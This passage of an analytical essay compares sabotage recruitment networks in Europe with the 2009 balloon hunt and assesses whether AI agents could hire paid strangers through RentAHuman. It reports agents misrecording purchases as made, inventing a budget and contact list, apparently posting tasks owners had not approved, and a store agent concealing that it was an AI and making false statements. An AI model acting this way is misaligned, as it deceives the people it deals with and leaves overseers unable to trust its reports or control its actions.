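The comparison looks different if it includes only people who did what the coordinator wanted. The MIT team received only 30 to 40 accurate reports, while the people on ICCT's list had carried out an attack, helped with one or been caught preparing one. A coordinator who needs two people to start a fire does not need thousands of sign-ups, so a small network does not necessarily mean that recruitment is difficult.

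Less is known about how quickly coordinators recruit people. ICCT's 151 incidents average about three a month across Europe. IISS, which counts differently, recorded 61 between September and December 2025, or about 15 a month. Neither figure measures how long a coordinator needed to find someone for a given attack. ICCT found that recruits often did minor jobs for little money before they attempted anything serious. If that is typical, a serious attack by a new recruit takes longer to prepare than the one-day balloon search in the DARPA Network Challenge.

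### Reluctance or secrecy

These networks may stay small because most people refuse to take part in something harmful, as DARPA hoped. Or enough people may be willing, but coordinators recruit privately and in small numbers to avoid the police.

Some of the evidence is consistent with strangers being reluctant to do this work. Russia has plenty of money and has been recruiting for years, yet more than a third of the people Schuurman studied took part in several operations, and more than a quarter worked in several countries. A coordinator with a large supply of willing strangers would have less need to reuse the same people. But experienced people are more useful than new ones, and ICCT thinks sending people from abroad makes them harder to catch.

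Public offers of money also seem to have had limited results. ICCT describes Russian-backed Telegram channels that offered UK residents between 100 and 2,500 pounds for acts ranging from vandalism to burning a police car. Investigators have linked the channels to graffiti on several Islamic sites in London in January 2025. Nobody has published how many people saw the offers, so the share who accepted is unknown.

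There is also good reason to think that the risk of detection keeps recruitment small. European officials were already watching the online accounts of the Russian mercenary group Wagner when these recruited a group of Britons in late 2023, and that helped them stop later attacks, according to Firstpost. A large referral campaign would be even more exposed. Suppose that each person who hears of a plot has a 1 percent chance of telling the police. If 10 people hear of it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent. For 100 people it is

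1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

and for 500 it is over 99 percent. The MIT team benefited from every additional person who heard about the balloons, including those who never signed up. For a saboteur, each of those people is a possible informer.

Both explanations can be true, since reluctant people are also the ones most likely to call the police. Some friends still recruit each other for harmful purposes. About 90 percent of the people on ICCT's list acted with at least one other person, and friends played a crucial part in bringing in the youngest. But these groups were small, and Schuurman describes the networks as hierarchical and divided into separate cells, unlike a referral tree that anyone can extend.

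Some recruits may also have felt little reluctance because they did not know what their tasks were for. IISS found that people asked to carry packages sometimes do not know the contents, and ICCT says many of the young recruits did not know who was paying them. Their participation does not show that they would have knowingly done harm for the same money.

Lists of known cases can't show how much strangers' reluctance, rather than secrecy, limits the number of cases recorded. They leave out people who refused offers, attacks that passed for accidents, and plots that intelligence services have kept secret. The people police catch may also be less careful than those they miss, so known cases could make paid strangers look less reliable than they are. Refusals would be easier to recover than undetected attacks. Police in Europol's task force arrested 84 suspected recruiters in six months, and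 any messages they seized might show how many people turned down an offer for each one who accepted.

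## AI agents as coordinators of paid strangers

The sabotage cases in Europe show that a coordinator in another country can use only messages and payments to get strangers to carry out physical tasks. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions such as sending emails or filling in forms, can also send messages and payments.

### The argument that an AI could hire people

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) argues that a marketplace where programs can post tasks and pay for them removes most of the work of finding accomplices. Security planners usually assume, according to the paper, that attackers must find them in person, in encrypted chats or on hidden forums, and that this slows attackers down. In Mehta and Deshkumar's view, the question is now "What can AI agents pay a human to do?" They compare the marketplaces to services that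 pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, except that the marketplaces sell programs physical action instead of human perception.

A crowdsourcing marketplace can hold the payment in escrow until the worker finishes, so strangers need less trust in each other. Workers see only their own task, not what it is for. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, warns that filters would need to check combinations of steps that each look harmless.

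RentAHuman is the best-known marketplace of this kind. In *RentAHuman*, their profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, its founders describe "AI creating and coordinating work in the physical economy" as a more exciting business opportunity than people using AI for digital work.

An AI agent may not be able to coordinate paid strangers alone. Many services require a phone number or identity document to open an account. An agent can spend only money it has access to, and people may not trust software to pay them. The marketplace, the email provider or the company that runs the AI model can also cut off the agent's access.

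Identity and payment checks hinder an agent much less if someone lends it a verified account and a bank card. Mehta and Deshkumar directly observed only one kind of attacker, a person using software to post abusive tasks. They found signs that agents may have posted tasks their owners had not approved, but no cases of outsiders hijacking an agent to hire people.

Platforms could also screen tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts, and tried them on 303 RentAHuman listings. The rules flagged 52, and the researchers considered all but one of these abusive. But they wrote the rules after reading the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and a careful poster could reword a request. (The paper's six categories of abuse add up to only 35 listings.)

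### RentAHuman's profiles and tasks

RentAHuman launched on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that 130 people had offered their services by the next morning. The total reached 1,000 a day later, and another 145,000 joined the day after that. That is about 100 sign-ups a minute, roughly 50 times the MIT team's rate in the balloon hunt.

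RentAHuman reported 539,000 workers within two weeks and 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). In December, it advertised more than 787,000 profiles, an increase of less than 2 percent since July. These are the company's own figures. Aaron S. reported for BitDegree that when the platform had about 26,000 accounts, its founder, Alexander Liteplo, admitted that some could be duplicates or impersonations.

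Creating a RentAHuman profile is free and does not commit anyone to work. In March, the platform had about 590,000 workers, and co-founder Patricia Tani told Becher that they had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if a different person did each job, less than 1 percent of the workers had completed one. In December, the homepage showed the number of profiles but not of completed tasks.

Becher also reports 11,300 active tasks, but that figure probably counts openings for workers, not separate listings. On 20 February, the homepage showed 12,049 tasks, while Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 public listings with exactly 12,049 openings in total. A single listing could offer 500 people a dollar each to follow a social media account.

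According to the paper's table, requesters had filled fewer than 1 percent of those places, though the paper's text gives 295 filled places, or 2.4 percent. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker.

A shortage of willing people doesn't explain this, since the same table shows almost 30,000 applications, about 2.5 for each place. Some requesters may get the work done without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a task by following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. If this is common, people did more work than the figures show and weren't paid for the extra work.

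For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on May 31. Requesters had cancelled 531 of them. RentAHuman hosted all but one of the listings, and two rival marketplaces had only one between them. The study covers what requesters asked for but not what workers did, so it can't show how many tasks they completed.

### Who posts the tasks

RentAHuman advertises itself to AI agents, but people post most of its tasks. Liteplo confirmed this to Pérez Colomé (2026) in *Hire a human* and said that these people run or use agents. Of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's sample that offered actual tasks, 676 were labeled "human" and 72, posted under only 20 names, had a label linking them to an agent or bot.

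The labels on listings are unreliable. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings had come through channels meant for software, but all 99 were labeled "human". One account had posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation. But a person can write a script that posts tasks, so this doesn't show that an AI decided what to ask for.

Workers were almost as likely to apply for tasks posted through software (about 4.8 percent of views led to an application) as for tasks posted through the website (5.5 percent). Workers saw a label identifying the requester as human, so these rates don't show that people are happy to work for an AI.

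### What happened when people tried it

Some people do get paid. Pérez Colomé reports that the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler used RentAHuman to offer $70 to someone who would stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. Someone did it, although Weiler had made the offer, not an AI. In Porto, another person accepted nine euros to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, though the listing gave no reason. So at least some people will do something odd but harmless for a small payment without knowing why.

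WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his labor to AI agents for two days and earned nothing, despite asking for only $5 an hour, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him first, so he applied for tasks himself. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Rogers wrote that this gave him "the ick". According to the article, he also found that company founders were closely directing some of the supposedly independent agents.

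Other people applied for tasks that should have made them suspicious. Mehta and Deshkumar report that a request to create Gmail accounts for someone else received 87 applications, and a request for help with one-time login codes received 79. They don't say how many applicants would have completed the tasks. Applicants also didn't have to ask friends to join them, so these cases don't show whether such tasks would spread through referrals.

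### The AI Village events

AI Village is a public experiment by the organization AI Digest, in which several AI agents have their own computers, internet access and a group chat that visitors can join. On 15 May 2025, its agents began working on a plan to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people gathered in Dolores Park in San Francisco, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* puts attendance at about 25. (AI models wrote this timeline and AI Digest's summaries of the 2026 events, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.)

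The agents took 34 days, although they ran for only two hours each weekday, or about 50 hours in total. They sent eight emails to venues in 26 days. The OpenAI model o3 made up a budget, and another agent negotiated with a venue before learning that it cost $7,500. o3 also referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts, and the agents spent four days looking for it while people repeatedly told them there was no such list.

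People solved several of these problems. AI Digest's staff told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a park. Visitors to the chat helped the agents get past CAPTCHAs and showed them how to paste a working link to the sign-up form. A volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, ran the event on the day, and AI Digest arranged the livestream.

In February 2026, AI Village agents tried to organize park cleanups. They got 13 sign-ups in five days, ten for a park in the Bronx and three for one in San Francisco, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*. Their formal requests for human helpers got no replies. One volunteer who came across the project offered to publicize it on Tumblr and organized a group of four. She also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative. The agents' documents gave the wrong address for the Bronx park, which would have sent volunteers to a park three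 miles away. An agent noticed the error on the second-to-last day of preparations.

Newer models organized another San Francisco event in June 2026. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, they chose a venue on the first day and held the event on the sixth. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did. By the day of the event, Anthropic had suspended access to one of the models, Claude Fable 5, because of a US export-control directive.

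Planning took far less time than in 2025, perhaps because of human help as well as better models. AI Digest had assigned Schiavo, by then an experienced event organizer, to assist from the start. She suggested two venues, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the evening. The agents wrote the schedules, signs and instructions, and caught an error in the venue's address before it appeared on the flyers.

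There are weaker examples too. OpenClaw Manchester (2026), the website for a meetup held on 1 April, credits an AI agent called Gaskell with organizing the whole event. This is the organizers' claim, and it doesn't show how much people helped. AI Village agents also ran a public appeal for Doctors Without Borders, which raised $115 from three supporters according to one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026). An earlier AI Village fundraiser raised about $2,000.

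### Which parts of the job agents can do

In the balloon hunt, the MIT team had to write an appeal, sign up thousands of people, sort true reports from false ones and pay the finders. AI agents in 2026 could do parts of each job, with varying success.

AI agents can write appeals. One volunteer for the San Francisco cleanup said an agent's article on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. Agents can also recruit individuals. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an agent at Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses, advertised for a barista, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. Luna, the agent that manages the company's San Francisco store, hired two full-time workers.

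Coordination is harder for an AI agent when it deals with many people at once. In a test by about 25 journalists at Fortune, an Andon Labs agent called Vendo had to buy supplies for a conference. It received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before, and the supplies arrived barely in time. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agent gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred requests in parallel.

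A coordinator could give each conversation to a separate copy of an agent, but the copies would need an accurate shared record. On the day of the June event, AI Village agents several times repeated a job another agent had already done. None of these trials involved thousands of people, so they don't show whether an agent could have handled the MIT team's 4,400 sign-ups.

Agents have had mixed results in checking evidence. When a Fortune editor sent Vendo a forged letter on hotel letterhead, it rejected the instructions. But when a guest at the June event held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently gave three different wrong answers. An agent that makes such mistakes could easily confuse a decoy balloon with a real one. Mehta and Deshkumar describe software that asked RentAHuman workers to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address, where a program could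 collect them without human review. Collecting answers this way doesn't establish that anyone made the call.

Payment is technically simple. RentAHuman lets an agent choose a worker, review the proof and release the money from escrow. The legal side is harder for an agent to handle alone. Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, and the company says nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgment.

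### Comparison with the 2009 teams

The table compares the AI Village events with the MIT team's search.

| Effort | Time from start to event or result | Signed up | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT balloon team, 2009 | About 48 hours | About 4,400 before the launch | More than 200 reports, 30 to 40 of them accurate |
| AI Village story event, 2025 | 34 days | 8 known two days before | 23 to 25 |
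| AI Village park cleanup, February 2026 | 5 days of recruiting | 13 | Not recorded |
| AI Village showcase, June 2026 | 6 days | More than 70 | 15 |

On average, the MIT team signed up 70 people about every 35 minutes. But it offered prize money and was competing in a widely publicized contest. AI Village had much less publicity and asked people to give up an evening or clean a park. A fair test would give an agent and a human team the same budget, audience and task.

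The four agents in 2025 ran for a total of about 200 hours, or nearly nine hours for each person who attended. Even if the four people who started the MIT team had worked around the clock for four days, they would have spent about five minutes per sign-up and about 11 hours per accurate report. The MIT team's advantage in effort is therefore clear for sign-ups but not for completed tasks. Attending an event also takes more time than reporting a balloon.

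### Limits of agents and limits of any coordinator

Some of the failures were mistakes a human organizer would be unlikely to make, such as spending four days looking for a mailing list that didn't exist or failing to recognize a coat hanger. Agents may make fewer of these mistakes as models improve.

Credibility is also a particular problem for agents. Luna did not tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Hiding this may help an agent recruit, but people who find out may trust it less. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, reports that Luna also made false statements about the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors.

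Other problems, such as finding seeds, would affect a human coordinator just as much. In 2025, an AI Village agent had just over 400 Twitter followers, while George Hotz had tens of thousands in 2009. In June 2026, acceptances reached 37 after AI Digest's newsletter went out, so the agents were partly relying on an audience that people had built.

About four in five people who accepted the June invitation did not attend, but a human host might have had similar trouble with turnout at a free event.

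Like other standing pools, RentAHuman may have few members near any given place. If its 787,000 profiles were spread evenly over the world's population, a town of 30,000 people would have about three. Neither study of the platform measured how long requesters waited for someone to finish a task.

An agent can speed up only its own part of the work. It could probably build a sign-up website much faster than Riley Crane, who spent two nights on the MIT team's. But in the balloon hunt, people typically joined about nine hours after their recruiters did, and much of that delay was the time people took to notice messages and decide what to do.

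### Forecasts

Petersson told Lichtenberg that AI could already replace the people who run a vending machine business, and might do the same at a company like Walmart in about two years and in health care in about five. He expects AI to be smarter than humans within two or three years, but thinks some industries will take longer because of regulation and unpredictable physical conditions. These are rough guesses by someone whose company builds such agents, and they concern management, not how quickly strangers would respond to an offer.

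Mehta and Deshkumar describe how an automated system could post tasks, choose workers, adjust pay according to the number of applicants, and expand without more effort from its operator. This assumes that enough workers would accept and that the platform would not intervene. Their February data supports the first assumption better than the second, since people applied in large numbers but simple rules could have caught much of the abuse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for repeating the measurements on other platforms and at other times before drawing general conclusions. It also lists unsolved problems that could slow such a system, including how to authenticate workers' evidence without invasive surveillance and who is liable when an agent's instructions are illegal or dangerous.
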